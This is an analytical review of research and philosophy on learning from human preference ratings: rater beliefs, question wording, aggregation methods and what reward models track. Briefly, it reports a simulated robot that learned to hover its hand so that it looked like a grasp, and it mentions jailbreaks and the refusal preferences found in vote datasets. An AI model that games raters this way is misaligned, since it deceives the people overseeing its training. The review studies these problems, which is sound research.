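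Expert ratings cost more than ordinary ones. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal practitioners assessed machine-written work on 30 tasks, both by scoring it against an expert rubric and by choosing between pairs. *JudgmentBench* estimates that their time was worth $48,500 for about 3,070 judgements, or roughly $16 each. Lambert puts the cost of an ordinary comparison at about $1.

Ratings also depend on whether people read or hear the answers. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of text with ratings of audio. People who listen to two answers can be swayed by which one they heard last. Researchers can correct for this if raters score the answers on a continuous scale, but not if they only pick a winner. Even moderately reliable ratings needed three or four raters per item.

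*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how wording affects ratings. It uses a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The dataset included three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. In about 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

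The researchers conclude that this rater responded to the surface wording. But if she knew little about reactors, she may have mistaken the second request for ordinary engineering. In that case, her attitude to nuclear accidents didn't change, and she was wrong about what the plan would do.

### What the rater believes happened

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 account of early experiments, describes a well-known example of such a mistake. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

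Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what developers can learn from a rating if they know what the rater believed. They assume that a person values behaviour for certain features, and that the values add up:

value of the behaviour = Σ (strength of each feature) × (how much the person values that feature)

The person's rating follows the same formula, except that it uses the strengths she *believes* the features have:

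rating = Σ (believed strength of each feature) × (how much the person values that feature)

Suppose that the rater values holding the ball at 10 and hovering in front of it at 0, and that no other feature matters. In the misleading video the robot hovers without holding the ball, so its behaviour is worth 0. The rater gives it 10 because she believes that it is holding the ball and not hovering. A developer who assumes that she saw what happened will infer that she values hovering at 10 and will train the robot to hover, whereas one who knows what she believed will correctly infer that she values holding the ball at 10.

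The second developer still doesn't know how the rater values hovering. She never believed she was watching it, so her rating would have been 10 whether she valued hovering at 0, 10 or −5. The developer can find out by showing her the same trick from the side. She now sees the hand hovering and rates it 0. Her rating of the misleading video is still useful evidence of how she values holding the ball, even though she misjudged what the video showed.

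Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The person's values remain ambiguous if they could be changed in a way that leaves all her ratings the same but alters the value of some possible behaviour. The ambiguity disappears if the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the strengths that she believed she saw in the examples. Prior knowledge about her values can also reduce it. In another of their examples, a rater checks four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Her ratings are then compatible with *liking* security flaws, because she never thought she was looking at one. Adding a single piece of code in which she does notice a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first flaw. Raters therefore have to recognise each important kind of fault at least sometimes, but they don't have to understand everything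 they see.

All of this assumes that the developer knows what the rater believes. From the ratings alone, the developer can't tell whether the rater thinks the robot is holding the ball or sees the gap and likes the pose. The developer also has to choose the right features. A single feature called "goodness" could describe any rater, but the developer would already need to know what the rater values to know how much goodness each behaviour contains.

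As a practical approach, Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations as the features. To imitate the rater's beliefs, a developer might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. They mostly assume that raters report exact scores. When raters only make comparisons, the method's guarantee holds only in special cases.

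Lang and Forré in effect idealise the rater by correcting her beliefs and keeping her values fixed. This is reasonable for the robot hand, where she was only wrong about the hand's position. It is less safe if learning the truth would change what she cares about, as in Sobel's example of the first kiss.

Raters may also have beliefs about what an AI system will do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who prefers the cliff road may be overestimating the car, and training on her preference could lead the car to drive off the cliff.

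To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the rules and overtook safely, and another a video of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, all legal. After attention checks, each group had 46 people. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

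Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the system currently behaves before asking for their preferences. In their view, this is manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative. In their simulations, training usually went best when the ratings were based on an error rate close to the agent's real one. But for an agent that made random moves 10% of the time, ratings based on the assumption of a flawless agent gave better results than ratings based on the correct error rate.

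### Training raters to fit the formula

People with the same values and beliefs can still rate differently, because they may take "better" to mean different things. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, is a poor decision with a good outcome. When people compare clips of an AI system's behaviour, they might judge each clip by the rewards collected during it (its partial return) or by how far the choices in it fell short of the best available ones (its regret). A developer who assumes that raters use one of these measures when they use the other will draw the wrong conclusions about what the raters value.

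Most researchers look for the model of how people form preferences that fits best. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to follow a chosen model. They taught volunteers a delivery game with fixed rewards, so that everyone knew what counted as success, and then had them compare short paths through it.

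In one experiment, the screen showed each path's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43 others, while a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but both groups' judgements moved towards the measure they saw (p < 0.01). In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the measures, then hid the numbers. With ten people per group, training on either measure moved judgements towards it (p < 0.01). The researchers then repeated the training but collected comparisons in a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. People trained on partial return still applied it (p < 0.01), but training on regret had no measurable effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. The untrained group's judgements were also fairly close to regret already, which left less room for training to move them closer.

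The easiest method was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return (p < 0.05), while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. These groups had nine people each. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped that people would consider both the rewards so far and the prospects at the end of the path. The shift in that direction wasn't significant, but there was a significant, unintended shift towards regret.

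The training and wording experiments used very small groups, and the statistical tests compared individual judgements even though each person supplied many, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, the ratings changed while the researchers kept the rewards fixed, which makes it hard to treat a rating as a direct reading of someone's values.

Such training usually helped the developer's algorithm recover the rewards, although training people on partial return made the results worse in the original game. Whether the training is legitimate depends on the raters' role. Designers may teach raters any method they like if the raters are extending the designers' judgement, but if the raters are supposed to have authority, teaching them how to judge takes away some of the independence that their authority requires.

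### Ratings that create a preference

A false belief or an ambiguous question can obscure a rater's values, but she may also have had no preference until someone asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that asking for a preference is itself an intervention. It cites classic experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. After choosing between two things, people also tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly holds that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. It suggests that AI systems should learn the evaluative concepts people use to construct them, and not only the resulting choices.

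Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. They suggest that the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 cases where a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

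The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't measure how often raters lack a preference. Across 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, about 20% received scores at least 15 points apart. Some of these gaps may come from raters using the 100-point scale loosely, which would matter less if they compared two answers directly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

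In the dataset on harmful requests, such inconsistencies did not average out over many raters, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient. Removing them raised the average harm score by about 13 points and reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may be an artefact, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

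The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related worry at a talk in 2022, recorded in the post *A philosopher’s critique of RLHF*. The speaker had described how people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing videos. Paul pointed out that those people already knew what a backflip was. When something entirely new happens, such as a pandemic or the arrival of the internet, earlier judgements about what is better may no longer apply. In the comments, one reader objected that developers could train a system to ask people questions when it is uncertain about their preferences. Another replied that sometimes several outcomes are equally compatible with how people have been so far, and that we bring one about by picking it. The post's author added that the system would also have to be uncertain in the right cases.

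A system could use the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, asking the same question again later or in different words and treating changed answers as a sign that the person has not made up her mind. The tests would miss people who consistently understand a question in an unintended way, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

Asking works well when the person already has an answer. A patient may know that she prefers plain numbers to reassurance, and a chatbot can find this out with one question. If she has never thought about it, the question prompts her to form a preference, and its wording may influence which one she forms. Asking is still better than guessing, because she can find out what is at stake and take her time. But her answer is then a decision, and developers shouldn't treat it as evidence that she already had a preference. She is entitled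 to make that decision about her own conversations, but it doesn't tell a developer what other patients want.

A response-dependent account has the same problem. If a person would respond one way to one fair wording and the opposite way to another, the account gives no definite verdict unless its conditions specify the wording.

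## Turning raters who disagree into one score

Even if every rater had a settled preference and there were only one fair way to ask about it, raters could still prefer different answers. Defenders of a dispositional theory then have to say what is valuable despite the disagreement, and developers have to produce a single score.

### When "we" are not disposed alike

Lewis defined values by what "we" would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Suppose Rosa and Tom both imagine a solitary life fully and accurately, and Rosa wants to want that life but Tom doesn't. Andy Egan describes the dilemma this creates. If "we" means everybody, a solitary life is not a value, and if people differ about enough things, nothing is. Every claim that something is valuable would then be false, a view philosophers call an error theory. If "we" means people like the speaker, there is only value-for-Rosa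 and value-for-Tom. Rosa and Tom can then both be right, but they are talking about different things when they seem to disagree. Lewis starts with all human beings and narrows the group when necessary. This avoids the error theory, but it leads to value-for-Rosa as soon as people turn out to differ.

Contextualism is the view that the content of "valuable" changes with the speaker, as the content of "I" does. In *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes*, Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen (2022) explain a further objection that Egan makes to this view. When Rosa says that a solitary life is valuable, a contextualist takes her to mean that her group is disposed to value it. Tom can believe the same thing about her group, as an anthropologist might, without feeling at all drawn to living alone. So the content of Rosa's belief can't be what makes her judgement an evaluation.

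Egan's own answer, de se relativism (from the Latin for "about oneself"), builds on Lewis's theory of belief. Suppose two hunters both believe that a bear is behind the first hunter. The first runs, while the second reaches for his gun. Lewis explained the difference by treating belief as ascribing a property to oneself. The first hunter ascribes to himself the property of having a bear behind him, and the second ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where a bear is behind his friend. On Egan's theory, to judge that a solitary life is valuable is to ascribe to oneself the property of being disposed, under ideal conditions, to want to want it. Rosa has this property and Tom lacks it, so she is right to ascribe it to herself and he is right not to. Their judgements are still incompatible, because they concern the same property and nobody can both have and lack it.

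Incompatibility isn't enough for disagreement, however. If Rosa thinks "I am tall" and Tom thinks "I am short", nobody could be right in thinking both, yet they don't disagree. Egan therefore adds an account of conversation. Someone who hears "I am happy" learns something about the speaker, but Egan (2021) suggests in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* that someone who sincerely accepts "Vegemite is tasty" ascribes to himself a disposition to enjoy Vegemite. This makes sense if the people talking assume they are alike in the relevant way. On that assumption, Rosa's making her claim is a way of inviting Tom to see himself as someone who would want to want a solitary life, and he declines.

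Jabbari and colleagues object that Egan's appeal to assumed similarity fails. If Rosa and Tom are alike, one of them is mistaken, so this isn't a disagreement in which both are right. If they differ but think they are alike, they are arguing on a false assumption. If they know that they differ, it is strange to say that Tom could accept Rosa's claim only by ascribing her disposition to himself. A contextualist could also use assumed similarity to explain disagreement. Egan's complaint about the anthropologist also applies here, because Tom can believe that Rosa has the disposition she ascribes to herself and remain unmoved.

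Egan also replies that conflicting attitudes may be enough for disagreement. If Rosa and Tom are a couple choosing where to live, they can't both get their way. This is plausible, but philosophers who deny that value judgements are beliefs give the same explanation, so it does little to support a theory that treats them as beliefs. Dreier (2009) argues more generally, in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, that the alternatives to contextualism do not solve the problem as promised.

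Evers also raises a metaphysical objection. He argues in *Relativism and the Metaphysics of Value* that relativism requires states of affairs very different from anything else we know to exist. Egan thinks his version needs no unusual facts, because something about Rosa makes her judgement true, and the only controversial commitments concern how people represent the world. That seems a fair reply, but it means that a solitary life has no property of being valuable that Rosa and Tom could discover.

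Egan's theory works best for people who are mostly alike and are still finding out where they differ. A developer who pools raters' comparisons makes a similar assumption about the raters. The Bradley-Terry model explains every choice by one set of scores plus chance, so it can't distinguish a lasting difference between Rosa and Tom from one person wavering.

### What the formula does with a split

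Suppose raters see three answers to the question about blood pressure. A is the reassuring answer, B gently recommends an appointment soon, and C is the blunt answer. Of the raters, 55% want as much comfort as possible and rank A over B over C. The other 45% want a clear warning, preferably a kind one, and rank B over C over A.

A beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so it wins every majority vote. But B beats C unanimously, which gives B an average win rate of (45 + 100) / 2 = 72.5%. A's average is 55% and C's is 22.5%. If developers sample the three pairs equally often and fit the Bradley-Terry model, B comes first. With C's score set to 0, A gets about 0.99 and B about 1.52. These scores imply the wrong percentage for every pair, and for the first pair they imply the wrong winner:

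| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The reason lies in how training stops. The scores settle when the pushes from all the comparisons balance for every answer. With evenly sampled pairs, this happens when, for each answer i,

sum over all other answers j of (share who prefer i to j) = sum over all other answers j of σ(r(i) − r(j))

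The left side is the answer's actual average win rate multiplied by the number of opponents, and the right side is the same quantity predicted from the scores. For A, the predicted 37% and 73% average 55%, which matches its actual average. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, and so a higher predicted average. The scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as their average win rates.

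This is the order produced by the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Here A gets two points from 55% of raters and none from the rest, an average of 1.10. B averages 1.45 and C averages 0.45. Dividing each average by two, the number of opponents, gives the win rates above. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that ordinary preference learning combines choices by Borda count when those choices depend on information the model isn't given, which they call hidden context. Hidden context includes both who the rater is and what a rater happens to be paying attention to.

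Ranking B first may be reasonable, because 45% of raters put A last and none put B last. B also happens to be the better medical advice.

A more serious problem is that the order of A and B depends on things unrelated to either of them. C is nobody's favourite, but if we remove it, A scores 0.20 higher than B. The order also changes if developers compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare either of them with C. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers the policy generated, so which answers it tends to produce can determine which of two answers scores higher. To fix the score, a response-dependent account therefore has to specify the alternatives and how often raters see each pair, as well as the subject, the response and the conditions.

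### When no score can match the majority

In this example, giving A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0 would agree with every majority vote, although training doesn't produce that order. In other cases, no set of scores can agree with every majority vote.

Suppose that a third of raters rank a warm answer over a detailed one over a short one. Another third rank detailed over short over warm, and the rest rank short over warm over detailed. Two-thirds of raters then prefer warm to detailed, two-thirds prefer detailed to short, and two-thirds prefer short to warm. This is a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, another eighteenth-century Frenchman. A score that matched these majorities would have to satisfy

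r(warm) > r(detailed) > r(short) > r(warm)

so the warm answer would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, since each has an average win rate of 50%, and so it predicts an even split on pairs where two-thirds of raters agree.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, cycles are the only obstacle to a score that always gives the higher number to the answer most raters prefer. This holds whatever formula links scores to percentages. The argument just given shows that a cycle rules out such a score. If there is no cycle, we can construct one. Some answer must be unbeaten, because if a majority preferred something else to every answer, we could keep moving to the preferred answer until we returned to one we had already visited,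 completing a cycle. We give the unbeaten answer the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

How often do cycles occur? With three answers there are six possible rankings. When Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing raters among the six, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They also prove that for three or more raters and n answers,

probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

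where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds if every ranking is equally likely. It also holds in a model where each answer has a weight within fixed bounds, and a rater picks her favourite with a probability proportional to its weight, then her second choice from those that remain, and so on.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences. The theorem supports this less than it seems to. In the weighted model, the chance that a rater ranks one answer above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula itself. If the weights differ, a large enough panel judging a fixed set of answers would almost certainly show no cycle. Cycles become nearly certain because the number of answers grows while the panel stays the same size. A single cycle among thousands of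 answers may also do little harm if it involves only mediocre ones. The 6% figure is more informative about lasting differences between people, but it is calculated as if every division of opinion were equally likely, which isn't true of real populations.

Cycles can also arise when the voters are criteria instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used results from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, to compare pairs of language models by majority vote among three measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length. It found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. This doesn't show that cycles are common within a subject, because the search covered every trio of measures and one cycle was enough for a subject to count. But a single rater who prefers whichever answer wins on two out of three of accuracy, tone and brevity could likewise prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu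 and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each rater has a consistent ranking.

### Predicting a spread of scores

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer, which Siththaranjan and colleagues called distributional preference learning. In the blood pressure example, the model could predict that B always scores 2, C always scores 1, and A scores 3 55% of the time and 0 otherwise. If we draw a score for each answer and compare them, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B always beats C. The model now reproduces all three percentages, and the developer can see from the spread of A's scores that raters disagree about A.

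Such a model can represent some majority cycles, because independent draws can produce them, as certain sets of dice do. But with three answers, the smallest of the three majorities can't exceed about 62%, so the model can't represent the cycle in which each majority is two-thirds. If the developer assumes that each answer's scores follow a bell curve, no cycles are possible, because the answer with the higher average always wins the majority.

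The developer also has to choose an answer. A has the higher median, 3 against 2, but B has the higher mean, 2 against 1.65. B also has the higher tenth percentile (the highest score among the lowest tenth of draws), 2 against 0. Using the median favours the majority's preference here, while using a low percentile gives a small group of dissatisfied raters something close to a veto. The mean appears to count everyone, but it depends on how far apart the scores are, and comparisons only show which score is higher. If A scored 5 instead of 3, none of the percentages would change, but its mean would be 2.75, above B's. How strongly the comfort-seekers appear to care therefore comes from the developer's assumptions about the shape of the spread.

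Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The predicted spread helped identify prompts where the two aims conflicted. Scoring answers by a low percentile also made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Here the hidden context was the instructions given to raters, and giving harmlessness a veto was easy to justify. It would be harder to justify a veto if the low scores came from people who disliked an answer's politics.

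### Modelling groups of raters

Developers can also train separate scores for different groups. If they don't know who belongs to which group, an algorithm can guess each rater's group from her choices, fit scores to each group, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. In the blood pressure example, this would give one set of scores that ranks A first and another that ranks B first.

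The method needs several comparisons from each person. Suppose half of the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose by tossing a coin. With only one comparison per rater, even a large dataset can't distinguish two opposed groups from raters who are all indifferent. Economists call this an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well.

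Recent work applies the same idea to language models, whose pairwise choices can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several consistent orderings, and that pooling its choices makes them look incoherent. This possibility matters when an LLM judge replaces human raters, because pooled verdicts can look stable even if the judge's priorities change from one conversation to the next.

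Even with a score for each group, the developer still has to decide how the model should answer a patient whose group is unknown. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. With Borda points, this rule picks B, because B gets at least one point from every rater, while A and C each get none from one of the groups. But only the gaps between scores affect a reward model's fit, so the two groups' scores have no common zero. If we add ten points to all of the first group's scores for this prompt, the second group is worse off whichever answer the policy gives, and the rule picks the second group's favourite, B. If we add them to the second group's scores instead, the rule picks A. The developer therefore has to decide how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, because the choices within each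 group don't determine this.

Developers also have to decide which differences between raters deserve a separate score. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that people's social positions affect what they notice as well as what they value. For example, primatologists tended to explain social hierarchies by male behaviour, and this bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. They conclude that a more varied group of raters would produce more accurate models as well as fairer ones. They also draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who describes a kind of objectivity that takes a balanced position among different values but may exclude extreme ones, such as racist views. A developer who follows this advice needs a way to decide which views are extreme.

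The primatology example supports recruiting raters widely, but not keeping the groups' scores apart. The field improved because some researchers corrected others. If 55% of raters prefer the reassuring answer only because they don't know that a blood pressure of 150/95 is high, a group model will reproduce their mistake for people like them. Separate scores make more sense when informed raters still want different things and have authority over the question, in Coyne's sense, rather than supplying evidence about it.

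We can also keep dividing groups until each person has their own score. This is the second half of Egan's dilemma, where value-for-Rosa and value-for-Tom replace value. It may be acceptable when Rosa and Tom each talk to a chatbot in private, since each can get answers that suit them, but it doesn't help when one answer has to serve both, such as when a hospital writes a single leaflet for all its patients.

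### Replacing the score with pairwise preferences

A pairwise preference model takes two answers and estimates the probability that a rater would prefer the first. It doesn't have to give each answer a number, so it can represent the 55%, 55% and 100% in the blood pressure example, or a cycle of preferences. Meta and NVIDIA already use models that compare two answers.

Training then needs a new target, as there is no score to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, sets up a game between two policies. Each tries to produce answers that raters would prefer to the other's. The aim is to find the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

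maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(an answer from π is preferred to an answer from π′)

In the cycle of warm, detailed and short answers, a policy that always gave the warm answer would lose to one that always gave the short answer. The only policy that no opponent can beat gives each answer a third of the time. But a policy that maximises a score will always give the top-scoring answer if training goes far enough. In practice, developers penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model, which preserves some variety. Liu and colleagues study what happens as that penalty shrinks towards zero.

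They prove that, leaving ties aside, Nash learning always gives the same answer if and only if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. A cycle among the other answers makes no difference. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, and the policy gives the fourth answer every time. They present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but in the blood pressure example it would always choose A, which 45% of raters rank last. The Borda count, despite its faults, would have chosen that minority's first choice.

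Liu and colleagues reply that such a winner is unlikely when there are many answers. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so four times as many answers would make it about half as likely. With an even number of raters, it falls roughly as 1/n. These results use the same models as their theorem about cycles, in which the number of raters stays fixed while the number of answers grows. A winner may be quite common when there are many raters and only a few serious candidates.

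Nash learning weights every sampled comparison equally and, like a majority vote, ignores who made it. When it settles on a mixture of answers, each user therefore gets one at random, whatever they prefer. In the three-way cycle, someone who wants a short answer gets one a third of the time, and gets the detailed answer she likes least just as often.

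## What a trained reward model responds to

However developers pool raters' choices, the reward model they train also scores answers nobody has rated. Suppose it scores the reassuring answer about blood pressure higher than the blunt one. The model has made a mistake if a high score is supposed to mean that the advice is good, but it is probably right if a high score is supposed to mean that raters would approve of the advice. What would make it true that a reward model's scores track good answers rather than answers that raters approve of?

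### The disjunction problem

Philosophers of mind face a similar question about thoughts. On the simplest causal theory, a type of thought represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. On the simple theory, thoughts of this type represent "a cat or a small fox", since both cause them, so Joan has made no mistake. Nobody could ever make one, because anything that caused a thought would be part of what it represented. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory puts an "or" into thoughts where there shouldn't be one. If a reward model's high scores represented whatever causes them, they would mean "accurate or reassuring", and the reassuring answer's high score would not be a mistake.

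One solution is to consider just the conditions in which only the right cause produces the thought. Foxes don't make Joan think of cats when she sees them close up in daylight. For a reward model, these conditions might be medical questions so simple that raters always prefer the accurate answer. But on simple questions, the accurate answer is probably also the one that sounds right to a layperson. High scores then correlate with sounding right as reliably as with being right, so we can't use covariation to determine which of the two they represent.

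Jerry Fodor proposed a different test, called asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Foxes make Joan think of cats only because cats do. If cats stopped having this effect, foxes would too, but if she learned to recognise foxes, cats would still have it. By this test, her thought is about cats. For a reward model, the test is whether reassuring answers score highly only because accurate ones do. That might be the case if raters took a calm tone as a sign of expertise. But if raters simply enjoy reassurance, it would raise scores even if accuracy didn't, and by Fodor's test the scores would not be about accuracy alone.

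Other philosophers appeal to function. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, and similarly a thought could have the function of indicating cats and fail at it. On most versions of this view, a thing's function is what natural selection or a similar process, such as learning, selected it for. Fred Dretske saw that this can leave the function unclear. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but worked perfectly if it is to indicate magnetic north. Evolution selected for both, because the bacteria find the sediment by following the magnetic field.

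Developers use approval to find good advice, much as some bacteria use magnetic north to find sediment. Training acts like natural selection, keeping changes that lower the loss. Since the loss uses only raters' choices, training seems to give the scores the function of predicting those choices.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a signal represents depends instead on what uses it. Her example is a frog that shoots out its tongue when its eyes respond to anything small, dark and moving. The signal from its eyes represents food, because the tongue's function is to feed the frog. The procedure that trains the policy uses a reward model's scores. If a hospital runs that procedure to give patients sound advice, the scores represent sound advice. If a company runs it to keep people chatting, they may represent approval. Karen Neander objects that the frog's eyes can't have the function of responding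 to nutritional value, because they can't detect it. By her standard, the scores could represent accuracy only if the network can detect it, for instance because the base model learned enough medicine from its training text to register that 150/95 is more than a little high.

Developers can avoid this dispute by declaring that they designed the scores to measure accuracy. They can then call a high score for the reassuring answer an error, but the declaration doesn't change any score. Once the weights are fixed, the network's history doesn't affect its scores either. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", a perfect physical copy of himself created by accident. On most theories of function, Swampman's states would represent nothing, because nothing selected them. A reward model that got the same weights by accident would still score every answer exactly as the trained one does.

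What a reward model tracks depends only on how its scores vary, so we can study it without deciding what the scores represent. But the training data may not determine whether the scores will track accuracy in new cases.

Suppose that in 10,000 comparisons about everyday health questions, the more accurate answer is always the more reassuring one too, and raters always choose it. One reward model scores accuracy, another scores reassurance, and both score the chosen answer 3 points higher. Both have a loss of about 0.05 on every comparison, so even ten million more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the models. The two models rank the answers to the blood pressure question in opposite orders, because the more accurate answer there is the less reassuring one.

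Developers can add comparisons in which the more accurate answer is less reassuring, but these can teach a reward model to put accuracy first only if raters recognise the accurate answer and prefer it to a more attractive one. Where the data don't settle whether the model should favour accuracy or reassurance, the result depends on the network that developers started from and on how training changes it.

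### What separates chosen answers from rejected ones

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a way of finding out which properties go with raters' choices without deciding beforehand what to look for. They applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. The method has three steps:

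1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to rebuild each difference from a list of 32 features, of which only about four can be active for any one pair. The restriction encourages each feature to correspond to one recognisable kind of difference, such as the use of emojis.
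2. They show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to describe the difference in words. Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these verdicts correlate with its actual values.
3. They estimate how each feature affects the choice with the formula P(rater prefers A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it makes answers longer.

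These effects are correlations, so raters may not have chosen an answer because of the feature, but a reward model can learn the correlation either way. The table gives examples, with the change in an answer's chance of winning in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
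| | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values and controversial topics) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
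| | Suggests practical steps instead of a change of mindset | +17 |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

To see how much of raters' behaviour such features explain, the researchers compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They measured how often each method gave a randomly picked winner a higher predicted chance of winning than a randomly picked loser. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 67.2% and the reward model 76.6%. For each dataset, the researchers also calculated the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's. This share averaged 67%, but it was 93% on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF.

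On LMArena, a short list of describable differences predicts people's choices almost as well as a network with three billion parameters. People there may still value accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed the questions on which accuracy matters most, and they point out that embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Correctness may also be part of what the features miss on HH-RLHF. The method explains people's choices, not how a reward model works internally, and a reward model could predict those choices equally well from other properties.

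One experiment links a feature of the data to a reward model's behaviour. On LMArena, the feature for refusals was often strong when one answer properly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and most people voted for the answer that complied. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these votes, and it picked the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard benchmark, where guessing would get 25%. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 comparisons in which the feature was strongest and trained a new model. It got 46.2% right, and its performance on other subjects did not measurably change.

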